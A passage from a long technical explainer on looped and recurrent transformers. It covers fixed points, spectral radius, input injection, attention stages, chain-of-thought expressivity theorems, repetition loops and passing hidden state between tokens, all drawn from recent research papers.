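Another reason to add the input at every step is that the effect of the starting state fades in a contracting loop. A loop that halves its state ends near 0 whether it starts from 4 or from 10, so an input supplied only as the starting state is lost. If the loop halves its state and then adds the input, it settles at 8 for an input of 4 and at 10 for an input of 5, wherever it starts. Huginn starts from random noise, and Geiping's team wanted the final state to depend on the input but not on the starting state, a property known as path independence.

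They also tried giving the block information about which pass it was on, which makes the loop a non-autonomous system. This interfered with path independence and produced models that couldn't run for more passes than they had in training. In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that similar information lowered the loss at every additional pass. The results are compatible because Ladhak's team stayed within the trained range, where a block that uses this information can do better even if it has not learned how to handle later passes.

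### Each layer has its own fixed point

A block with three layers B1, B2 and B3 has reached a fixed point when a full pass returns the state X to itself:

B3(B2(B1(X))) = X

Applying B1 to both sides, and writing Y for B1(X), gives

B1(B3(B2(Y))) = Y

So Y, the state after the first layer, also returns to itself after a full pass. The same argument gives a fixed point after the second layer, and Blayney and colleagues prove that a block of any length has one after every layer. These fixed points can all be different, in which case the state goes through the same cycle on every pass.

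Suppose the first layer of a two-layer loop halves the state and the second adds 3. Starting from 0, the state at the end of each pass is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6. At 6, the first layer takes the state to 3 and the second returns it to 6, so the loop has settled even though each layer still changes the state by 3 on every pass. The layers also do different jobs, and their order matters: if they were swapped, the state at the end of each pass would approach 3 instead. This loop is therefore recurrent, but it also has stages and settles.

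### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues looked for such cycles in four language models.

| Model | Layers in prelude, block and coda | Usual passes in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes |

The retrofitted Llama is one of the models that McLeish and colleagues converted. Parcae is a looped model that Prairie and colleagues designed for stability.

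The researchers ran each model for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems. For every layer in the loop, they measured the distance between its state on each pass and its state on the 128th. This distance is always zero on the last pass, so the useful measure is how early it falls. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, it fell within a few passes and stayed low, while Ouro's states kept drifting.

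The change in Ouro's state from one pass to the next shrank to a low level, but shrinking steps don't guarantee a fixed point. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

When the states settle, the attention patterns must settle too, because the weights are the same on every pass. Blayney's team proved that a layer's attention pattern changes by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. In the experiments, a layer's pattern was most similar to its own patterns on other passes. This held even in Ouro over the first eight passes, so repeated attention patterns alone are not evidence of a fixed point.

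#### The spectral radius

To explain why input injection helps, Blayney and colleagues use a description from the Parcae work, which separates the linear part of a pass from the rest:

x(t+1) = M x(t) + W e + N(x(t), e)

Here e is the injected input, M and W are matrices, and N covers everything nonlinear. Without N, two runs with the same input whose starting states differ by d will differ by Mⁿd after n passes, because the injected term cancels. Any difference shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius of M is below 1, and otherwise some differences persist. At a radius of 0.5, eight passes shrink a typical difference to about 0.004 (0.5⁸) of its original size.

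Without input injection, M is the identity matrix, which has a radius of exactly 1 and so shrinks nothing. With injection, M is part of a learned matrix that combines the state with the input. Blayney's team showed that common random initialisations give M a radius below 1 in wide models, and that training didn't raise it back above 1. The measured radii were 0.45 for the retrofitted TinyLlama, 0.48 for Llama, 0.52 for OLMo 2 and 0.24 for Huginn. However, the team warns that the linear analysis does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the residual stream itself.

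Even where the analysis applies, the radius of M does not account for N, which contains the attention and the MLPs. System A from the first section changes x to x + (4 − 0.5x). If M is 1 and N is 4 − 0.5x, the radius is 1, yet the system settles. If M were 0.5 and N were 2x, the radius would be 0.5, but the state would grow by a factor of 2.5 on every pass.

A spectral radius below 1 also guarantees only that differences shrink eventually. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a radius of 0.5, but it turns a difference of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5) on the first pass. After eight passes the difference still has a length of about 0.6, whereas halving it on every pass would have left 0.004. The long runs are therefore better evidence of settling than the radii.

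Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer looped models with random weights, which separates the effect of the design from that of training. No design was stable without input injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation. One unstable design appeared to converge because the cosine similarity between passes approached 1 as its residual stream grew without limit. The same effect complicates the recovery experiments in ordinary transformers.

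#### Orbits and sliders

The states of some tokens never reach a fixed point, even in Huginn. Geiping and colleagues saw some states move in orbits over many passes, particularly on prompts that called for numerical reasoning, and others move steadily in one direction. These orbits differ from the cycle within a settled block, which returns to its starting point after every pass.

Blayney's team searched for these patterns across the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 per cent with a long prompt that Geiping's team had used, which describes the model as a careful and deliberate assistant. It was only 0.05 per cent with meaningless padding of the same length. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens. In each test, fewer than 3 per cent of the problems contained any, so orbits can't be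 Huginn's usual way of handling numbers.

The exact percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye. They count a token as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state for 90 per cent of the passes. A similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so a token counted as settled could still be moving in a small orbit.

### Stages inside every pass

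The central finding of Blayney and colleagues is that a looped block often goes through stages like those of an ordinary transformer and repeats them on every pass. Their main measure is a mixing score, based on the entropy of each token's attention weights divided by the highest value possible at its position. A score of 0 means that each token attends to only one token, and a score of 1 means that each token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. In the retrofitted Llama, each layer's score soon stopped changing from pass to pass, so the scores traced the same curve across the layers each time.

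They then correlated these curves with the curve for an ordinary model.

| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The retrofitted model's layers came from Llama, so a resemblance was likely. The curves for the retrofitted Llama and Parcae also include the prelude and coda, which run only once. The loop contains only 6 of the 14 layers on the retrofitted Llama's curve and 6 of the 18 on Parcae's. Ouro loops all its layers and was trained from scratch, so its moderate correlation is more relevant, though its design and training data differ from Llama's.

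Blayney's team trained small models from scratch that always made four passes. The loss applied only to the final output, so training did not require an early pass to resemble a complete forward pass. Blocks of 4, 8 and 12 layers nevertheless developed stages within each pass. The match with an ordinary model was closest without input injection. With input injection, the last pass matched better and the earlier ones worse.

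Once a block has reached its cycle, its stages must repeat, because each layer has the same weights and receives the same state as on the previous pass. Surprisingly, training divides the work among the block's layers in a familiar way, even though it could have spread one kind of operation over all of them.

The researchers also measured what the states contain. Linear probes trained to answer multiple-choice science questions did best on states from the middle of a pass, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. Ouro has no coda to turn its state into a prediction, so the block does this itself on every pass. In later passes, logit-lens accuracy fell in the early layers and then recovered, as if the model converted its prediction back into a form it could compute with.

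In Huginn, probe accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten passes and then levelled off, which is evidence of refinement from one pass to the next. But across the four models, the entropy of the lens predictions did not fall meaningfully from pass to pass, so an internal representation can improve without the predictions becoming steadily more confident.

#### Why Huginn is different

Huginn settles without going through the familiar stages of attention. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalisation, which stops a token's vector from developing the massive activations that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues linked to attention sinks. To test this explanation, Blayney and colleagues removed the output of the MLP that creates these activations in the retrofitted Llama. The retrofitted model's curve then no longer resembled the ordinary model's.

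This supports the explanation, although removing an early MLP may disturb the model in other ways. Huginn is a working language model whose recurrence and settling are well established, but it lacks the attention stages that ordinary models show, so neither recurrence nor settling requires those stages.

#### Changing the radius on purpose

Ouro and the retrofitted Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of stability, so Blayney's team trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix M. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0, trained with an average of 8 passes and a maximum of 16, and then ran the models for up to 128 passes.

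For the linear part alone, the fraction of a difference that survives is easy to calculate.

| ρ | After 8 passes | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

At 1.0, the residual stream kept growing, and the model's predictions deteriorated beyond the trained number of passes. Its attention stages also drifted. At 0.25, the stages stayed close to those of the 16th pass. The models were otherwise nearly identical, so this is good evidence that stability keeps the stages in place when a loop runs longer than it did in training.

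However, stability did not make the extra passes useful. Perplexity stayed roughly constant, as one would expect once the state had stopped changing. Strong contraction could even be a handicap. With ρ at 0.5, the linear part retains only 0.4 per cent of an intermediate result after eight passes, so the layers would have to keep rewriting any result needed for longer. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

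Their results also apply only to models with one looped block. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) examines a model with several looped blocks, each with one or two layers. The state in such a model can change on two scales, from pass to pass within a block and from one block to the next. This model is closer to the recurrent copies of DINOv2 that Jacobs and colleagues built, where each block finishes its repetitions before the next begins.

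### Solving for the fixed point

If a loop is going to settle anyway, a model can look for the fixed point without choosing a number of passes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, cite Blayney's findings as the motivation for a design of this kind, which they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first produces a proposal y₀ for the output. A smaller looped network T then refines it until

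y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver speeds up the search by combining several recent states, and stops when another pass would change the state by less than a set fraction. It starts from a reasonable prediction instead of zero, the starting point in a classical deep equilibrium model.

Training has to work out how a change in the weights would move y*. For a single number y* = f(y*, θ), calculus gives

dy*/dθ = (∂f/∂θ) / (1 − ∂f/∂y)

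The denominator accounts for the effect of y* on itself. In a version of System A with an adjustable target θ, f = y + 0.5(θ − y), so both partial derivatives are 0.5 and the formula gives 1, which is correct because the fixed point is the target. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad leave out the denominator, which would give 0.5 here, the right direction but half the correct size. In a test with a 60-million-parameter model, the full calculation improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and needed 4.8 times as much memory.

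Input injection was also important in the same small model. When the looped network received the proposal only as its starting state, 12.4 per cent of tokens converged within the step limit. Adding the proposal at every step raised this to 99.7 per cent and lowered perplexity from 51.92 to 34.05.

In larger models with the same parameter count and training data, the design beat both alternatives at every size, with lower perplexity on held-out text.

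| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370M | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770M | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

After training, the solver was almost unnecessary. The larger models did best with a single refinement step, and nearly as well with the backbone's proposal alone. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. During training, the backbone learns to predict the fixed point in one pass, even as the fixed point changes.

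This shows that a stack of layers without a loop can learn to produce the end point of a loop. So if an ordinary transformer's output is a fixed point of some operation, that is no evidence that the transformer reached it by repeating the operation.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Looped models often do better than ordinary ones, but the size of the benefit depends on whether the models are matched on parameters or on computation. If they have the same number of parameters, the looped model does more computation, and the comparison tests whether repetition adds anything. If they do the same amount of computation, the looped model has fewer parameters, and the comparison tests whether repeated layers can replace separate ones.

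#### Extra passes with the same parameters

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B into a looped model that repeats a block of four layers. They trained it and an ordinary version on the same 50 billion tokens. With four passes through the block, the looped model scored 5 to 12 percentage points higher than the ordinary version on all six maths benchmarks. On GSM8K, it scored 56.2 per cent with four passes and 40.9 per cent with one, compared with 44.1 per cent for the ordinary version.

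That last figure is an example of the loss at a single pass that Shen and colleagues also found. Ladhak and colleagues call this loss the one-loop tax, and part of the gain from extra passes only makes up for it. Their training method largely avoids the loss. Each pass takes a partial step towards the block's output, with a learned step size, and the model makes only one pass for the first three quarters of training. After that, every update combines examples with one pass and examples with several.

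They compared two models with ordinary counterparts that had the same data and backbone.

| Model | Ordinary | Looped, one pass | Looped, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.65 | 65.13 | 72.38 |
| 30B mixture of experts | 65.04 | 66.08 | 70.83 |

The scores are averages over ten tasks. In the 4B model, the three extra passes improved maths scores most, by 11.8 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500. The second pass alone produced 79 per cent of the average gain, and three passes together produced 96 per cent. These diminishing returns are consistent with a state that approaches a fixed point.

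Ladhak's result appears to conflict with Sukthanker and Cameron's, who found no benefit from looping a 4B model. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Sukthanker and Cameron added a loop to a finished model and trained it on about 5 billion tokens, while Ladhak trained a 4B model on roughly 250 billion tokens, varying the number of passes through the loop. If so, a model's middle layers do not benefit from looping until they are trained to.

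These gains all require extra computation. Four passes through the 24-layer block of Ladhak's models require 124 layer executions, compared with 52 for one pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that memory use also grows with the number of passes, because standard implementations store separate attention keys and values for each one. Ladhak and colleagues kept only the keys and values from the last pass and retained most of the benefit.

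#### The same computation with fewer parameters

*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that runs its 12 layers four times with an ordinary 48-layer model. Both used the same amount of computation to produce an output and trained on the same 100 million words. The researchers registered the comparison before they saw the final results. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the looped model scored 76.2 per cent and the 48-layer model scored 70.8 per cent.

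But an ordinary 12-layer model scored 75.2, and the looped model's lead of about one point could easily be chance with three training runs each. The 48-layer model had the lowest training loss, so it probably overfitted its small training set. Repeating layers avoided the harm of extra parameters here, but it isn't clear that the extra passes helped. A grammar test also doesn't measure multi-step reasoning.

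Hegazy and colleagues trained looped models with just over a third of the parameters of GPT-2 models and a similar amount of computation. The smallest looped model had a slightly lower loss than its ordinary counterpart (3.145 compared with 3.188), but the ordinary models had lower losses by 0.05 at medium size and 0.06 at large size. Doubling the training data put the medium looped model ahead, so the ranking depends on the training budget as well as the design.

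The models may rank differently on loss than on reasoning. Hotta's team summarises a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models had worse perplexity than deeper ordinary models that used the same amount of computation, but approached or exceeded them on reasoning tasks. Stored knowledge improves perplexity, and separate parameters help a model store it. Reasoning may depend more on how many operations a model can perform in sequence.

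Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested this on puzzles that require many dependent steps, using about 1,000 training examples for each task. With 27 million parameters, their model solved 91.4 per cent of hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of hard mazes, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none. The two models had the same number of parameters but did not use the same amount of computation. Solving for a fixed point does not always beat running a loop for a set number of steps. With 7 million parameters, their model solved 54.3 per cent of the Sudokus and 46.7 per cent of the mazes, while a simpler looped model called TRM solved 74.7 and 85.3 per cent, although TRM failed completely with 27 million.

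### What the extra passes compute

Better answers from extra passes don't show that each pass carries out another step of reasoning. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen decoded the state after every pass of their four-pass model. The most probable token was the same after every pass at 95.6 per cent of positions. When it changed, the new token had nearly always ranked in the top five after the first pass. The extra passes therefore mostly shifted probability between tokens that already ranked high, which looks more like refinement than a series of new intermediate results.

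Small shifts can still matter in a long answer. If 4.4 per cent of token choices change at some point during the passes, a 200-token solution contains about nine such changes, and a different number or operation at any one of them could change the rest of the solution.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave it short arithmetic problems, asked for only the answer, and decoded the state after each of 68 virtual layers. They used both the logit lens and the coda lens, which first runs the state through Huginn's two closing layers.

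The readings jumped up and down with every pass. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity", but the coda lens decoded the same state as digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't approach its prediction smoothly from layer to layer. But a model that had settled into a cycle would produce the same jumps, since each layer has its own fixed point and a lens may decode only some of them well. Progress in a looped model is easier to judge by comparing the states after the same layer on successive passes.

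Lu's team did this for 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly. In 2×3+1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model calculated in steps, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. Instead, both rose quickly during the first few passes, with the answer ranked higher. In most problems, the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they left this for later work.

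The rankings are only limited evidence against step-by-step calculation. Huginn solved only 19 per cent of the full set of problems, and it may have memorised some of the easiest sums. Lu and colleagues also read only the last token, so they would have missed an intermediate result at an earlier token.

Extra passes barely improved Huginn's accuracy on longer problems when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, and stayed at about that level up to 256. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9 per cent under strict marking and 38.1 per cent under more lenient marking. Writing also gave it more computation, because the model runs its whole loop again for every token. But the plateau after 32 passes suggests that adding more passes before an immediate answer would not have closed the gap.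 Once the state has settled near a fixed point, another pass leaves it almost unchanged, whereas a written token changes the input and so can move the fixed point.

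## Feedback through generated tokens

Ordinary transformers can also benefit from writing out their reasoning, and token feedback is the only loop they have.

### The paths a result can take

We can picture the computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Within a pass, each layer moves a result up one row, either in the same column or, through attention, into a later one.

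Models store and reuse the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier tokens, instead of computing them again. This adds no new paths for information, because each layer reads only its own stored keys and values.

Without token feedback, no path through a 32-layer model contains more than 32 layer steps, even if the text is 100,000 tokens long. Feedback allows longer paths because the token chosen after the last layer at one position becomes the input to the first layer at the next. Over 100 generated tokens, a path can pass through all the layers 100 times, for a total of 3,200 layer steps.

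This long path transmits little information. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so each token returned to the first layer carries at most about 16 bits, while the state it comes from contains hundreds of numbers. The rest of that state can reach later tokens only through attention at higher layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made a finer count to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. They count elementary operations on at most two numbers, so adding up T numbers takes log₂ T rounds. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the longest path between one written token and the next has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the text adds 20 operations to that path, whereas writing one more token allows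 more than 11,000 further operations in sequence. These are upper bounds, since a shorter circuit might compute the same function.

### What written steps add in theory

Longer paths matter only if some problems need them. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the model must read a list of n rearrangements, such as "swap the first and the fourth", and give the final order. The list can grow without limit, but the number of layers is fixed.

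Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds with a reasonable number of gates, where one gate can take a majority vote over many inputs. Tracking the cups is as hard as simulating any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed set of possible states. This task lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

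The limit rises with the number of steps the transformer can write before it answers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (logarithmic space) |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

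A short chain of generated tokens may add no computational power. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a tighter result for softmax attention, by which a transformer that takes about log n steps on an input of length n is still within TC⁰.

For the cups, the model can write the new order after every move. Each pass then needs only the last order and the next move, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The hard part is finding the next move in the list, which Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does by matching counts. Attention computes these counts by averaging, so a count of x appears as x/i at position i, and the same count looks different at every position. Normalising the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1 removes i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the counts are equal.

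The dot product barely distinguishes large counts that differ by one. It is 0.997 for counts of 3 and 4, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by only 5 parts in 10 trillion. An ordinary softmax would give tokens with those two larger counts almost the same weight. The construction therefore assumes saturated attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among the tokens with the highest score and ignores all others. It also assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, that a head can't attend to its own position, and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The upper limits in the table also hold without the assumptions about attention and normalisation.

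*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar result for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, if their vectors grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, the general form of the cup problem, especially for shallow transformers.

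*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, at least as large as the input, a budget of r(n)^(1+ε) solves strictly more problems, however small ε is. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines had implied this only for much larger increases, such as from r(n) to r(n)⁹. To close the gap, Le and colleagues added filler symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps became smaller relative to the input's length. They used this to show that if one small increase in steps solved no new problems, the next would solve none either. Repeating the argument would eventually give a large increase that solved no new problems, which contradicts the earlier result.

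All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do, not what training produces, and they apply to inputs that grow without limit. As with the family relations, a model could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, so 16 rounds of two layers each would be enough for 65,536 moves. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a particular model will fail on a list of 50 moves. It matters more in practice for problems with no known parallel shortcut, where a path of 32 steps may be too short.

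### Text that repeats itself

Because generated tokens become input, a model that always picks its most probable token often ends up repeating the same phrase or sentence. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia 160M continue 40 prompts this way for 320 tokens each. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, with a median length of 22 or 23 tokens. Farid treats these loops as attractors, but only in the sense that the recent part of the text repeats. The full state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so can't return to an earlier value.

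Sampling at random gives the model a chance to leave the loop. The temperature T sets how random the choice is: the model divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a low temperature favours the leading token more strongly. Let Δ be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of some other token. The chance of leaving at that step is

S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−Δ/T) over all the other tokens.

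With one rival token and a logit gap of 2, the chance of sampling the rival is 12 per cent at a temperature of 1, 1.8 per cent at 0.5 and 0.03 per cent at 0.25. At low temperatures, the chance of escaping the loop depends mainly on its smallest gap, Δ, and is roughly proportional to exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. The Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions has the same form, with the energy barrier in place of the gap.

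Farid recovered the barriers from the escape probabilities with a median error of 6 to 7 per cent. This is weak evidence about transformers, because the law follows almost directly from the softmax, as Farid acknowledges. The change in the barrier is more informative. In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the text, and the model then assigns a higher probability to the next copy.

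In most of the loops, a curve that levels off fitted the barrier's growth best, which means that the model eventually escapes if it writes for long enough. If the barrier kept growing steadily, the model could stay trapped forever. With a 1 per cent chance of leaving per cycle, half of all loops would last at least 69 cycles, but only about 1 in 23,000 would last 1,000. The temperature at which a loop seems permanent therefore depends on the length of the text. When the models sampled 200 tokens freely, 68 per cent of GPT-2's texts and 74 per cent of Pythia's ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, and none did at 0.9 or above.

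A real attractor should also draw the text back after a disturbance, and Farid's attempts to prevent loops in GPT-2 give some evidence on whether this happens. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of looping texts from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts stayed repetitive. Deleting the text back to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at a temperature of 0.5, but 91 per cent of the texts stayed repetitive. Exact loops are evidently easier to break than the wider tendency to repeat. Farid attributes the remaining repetition to the text already written, which these methods leave largely in place.

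The evidence that repetition is an attractor is fairly strong in these small, older models. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the final barrier rose with size, from 3.0 to 4.8. The escape law may matter less for models that reason at length. On 18 maths problems, Qwen3-0.6B never entered an exact loop. But at a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and it ran out of tokens on 13 of them.

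### Small changes that redirect an answer

In a chaotic system, the state stays within bounds but tiny differences grow exponentially, so a difference d becomes about d·exp(λt) after t steps, with λ above zero. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, claim to have found the hallmarks of chaos in written chains of reasoning. They used the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and always took the most probable token. They added a random disturbance of length at most 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings and compared the hidden states with and without it as the model wrote its answer.

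In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their states sometimes shrank. When the runs then produced different tokens, the distance jumped.

A threshold can produce this pattern without exponential growth. If the two leading tokens have logits of 5.0000 and 4.9999, raising the second by 0.0002 changes which token is chosen, even in a network that dampens most disturbances. The texts then differ, so the states differ. Exponential growth would normally appear earlier, as a steady rise in distance while the tokens still matched. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly and that the discrete tokens prevented a robust estimate of λ.

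The most useful experiment limited how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they did not diverge, because the runs filled the window with identical tokens before the disturbance could change one. With long windows, which still included the disturbed prompt, they diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward until the model chooses a different token.

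The other signs of chaos are harder to interpret. The states in the last layer had a fractal-like structure, but its estimated dimension depended on the distance measure, and random sampling disrupted the pattern. The study provides good evidence that a tiny change can redirect a long answer, but weak evidence for chaos in the strict sense, and its evidence about written text comes from a single small model.

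### Preparing for later tokens

Jaca and colleagues also conclude that a language model doesn't encode the distant future of its text but determines it during generation. Diverging runs can't establish this, because a model could have a definite plan for the rest of a sentence and still switch to another after a small change, if the two plans were almost equally likely.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of such plans in a Claude model writing rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, the model already represented candidate rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the second line with a different rhyme and wrote the words before it to fit, which suggests that the representation was not just a by-product of predicting the next word.

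The rhyme isn't written until the end of the line, so until then the plan can reach later tokens only through attention. This limits the layers where it can usefully form. In a model with 80 layers, a plan that forms at layer 70 can influence only the last ten layers at later tokens, while one that forms at layer 20 can influence the last 60. The same limit may help explain why Csordás and colleagues found that skipping most late layers at earlier tokens hardly affected later tokens. Late layers can specialise in predicting the next token partly because they have little opportunity to influence the tokens after it.

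A long computation therefore carries information forward in two ways. Written tokens return to the first layer but hold little information, while stored keys and values hold much more but are available only to the layer that computed them.

### Passing the state on directly

Some designs remove this trade-off by feeding hidden states from one token into the next. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, added such a connection to every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. After attention, layer l mixes the current state h with the output C that the same layer produced for the previous token:

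h̃ = (1 − α)h + α·Norm(C)

The MLP then processes h̃, and the layer's new output becomes C for the next token. Each entry of the vector has its own α, and after training, these values were between 0.024 and 0.035.

This connection moves information sideways without using up a layer, but it never moves information down. Coconut, a 2024 design, does move it down. Aviss describes it as inserting a phase between question and answer in which the final layer's state becomes the input for the next position, with no written token in between. The table applies the path count to 32 layers and 100 tokens or positions.

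| Connection added to ordinary attention | Longest path in layer steps |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| State passed along within each layer | 131 |
| Final state returned to the first layer | 3,200 |
| Written token returned to the first layer | 3,200 |

The figure of 131 counts the first layer of the first token, 31 moves up through the layers, and 99 moves sideways across the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the corresponding rule for recurrent networks: depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, rather than with their product. Aviss's model can also run its stack up to four times per token, which raises the figure to as much as 431.

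A possible path may still have little effect. With α near 0.03, about 3 per cent of the mixture comes from the previous token's state, and a direct copy of the state before that would make up less than 0.1 per cent. Information lasts longer only if the MLPs preserve or amplify it.

The training method also limits what the model can learn to pass on. An exact calculation would have to process the text one token at a time, so Aviss instead runs the model twice over the whole text. The first run leaves out the connection and saves every layer's output, so the saved outputs contain nothing from the state before them. The second run mixes those outputs into the next token. Aviss compared this shortcut with the exact calculation at 92 positions, and the most probable token was the same every time. This supports the shortcut, but it also means that on those short passages, what the state stream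 carried from more than one token back changed none of the model's top choices.

Aviss reports 61.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. This is 15.2 points above an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. But an oracle chose the best setting for each question, between one and four runs per token, so the score is what the design could achieve if the best setting were always known. Choosing this way can raise a score considerably, since four independent random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 68 per cent of the time. The result is therefore not yet good evidence that passing states along improves reasoning in normal use.

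Comparisons within the same trained model reveal more about the mechanism. At the first generated token, a second run through the stack always changed the state substantially, leaving on average only 64 per cent of its 1,024 most active entries the same. A probe on the state at that token could also predict whether extra runs would change the eventual answer. This suggests that the state contains information about how the answer will turn out, though the probe may detect only that a question is difficult.

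Most language models have no such connection and depend on what they write. Suppose one of them tracks the five cups through 100 moves and writes each new order as a single token. Every pass might assemble the input in its early layers, combine the last order with the next move in its middle layers, and raise the probability of the right token in its late layers. That stage description would be correct for all 100 passes but nearly the same for each, so it would leave out how the model gets from the first order to the last, which depends on the written orders that connect the passes.

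## How to design an experiment that separates the accounts

One can rewrite any stack of layers as a single rule that repeats. Let the state be a pair (h, l), where h is the residual stream and l is a counter that starts at 1. The rule F looks up the layer with that number, applies it and adds 1 to the counter:

F(h, l) = (f_l(h), l + 1) for l ≤ L

F(h, L + 1) = (h, L + 1)

After L repetitions, h is exactly the output of the original stack, whatever its layers do. The same rule applies at every step because the state now includes a step counter. Once the counter reaches L + 1, further repetitions change nothing, so the system has also reached a fixed point. By this reasoning, even a pipeline of 24 unrelated operations would count as recurrent and as having reached a fixed point.

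The rewriting works because F contains every layer's weights, so it doesn't shorten the description. Recurrence is an empirical claim only if the shared rule must be much simpler than the stack it replaces. Researchers have to decide in advance how much simpler it must be.

A recurrent copy can include a counter that signals the current step, as the copies of DINOv2 by Jacobs and colleagues do. The steps still share most of the rule if this signal only rescales some of a block's activity, but they share none of it if the signal selects one of 24 sets of weights. Many designs fall between these two.

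### A budget for the differences between layers

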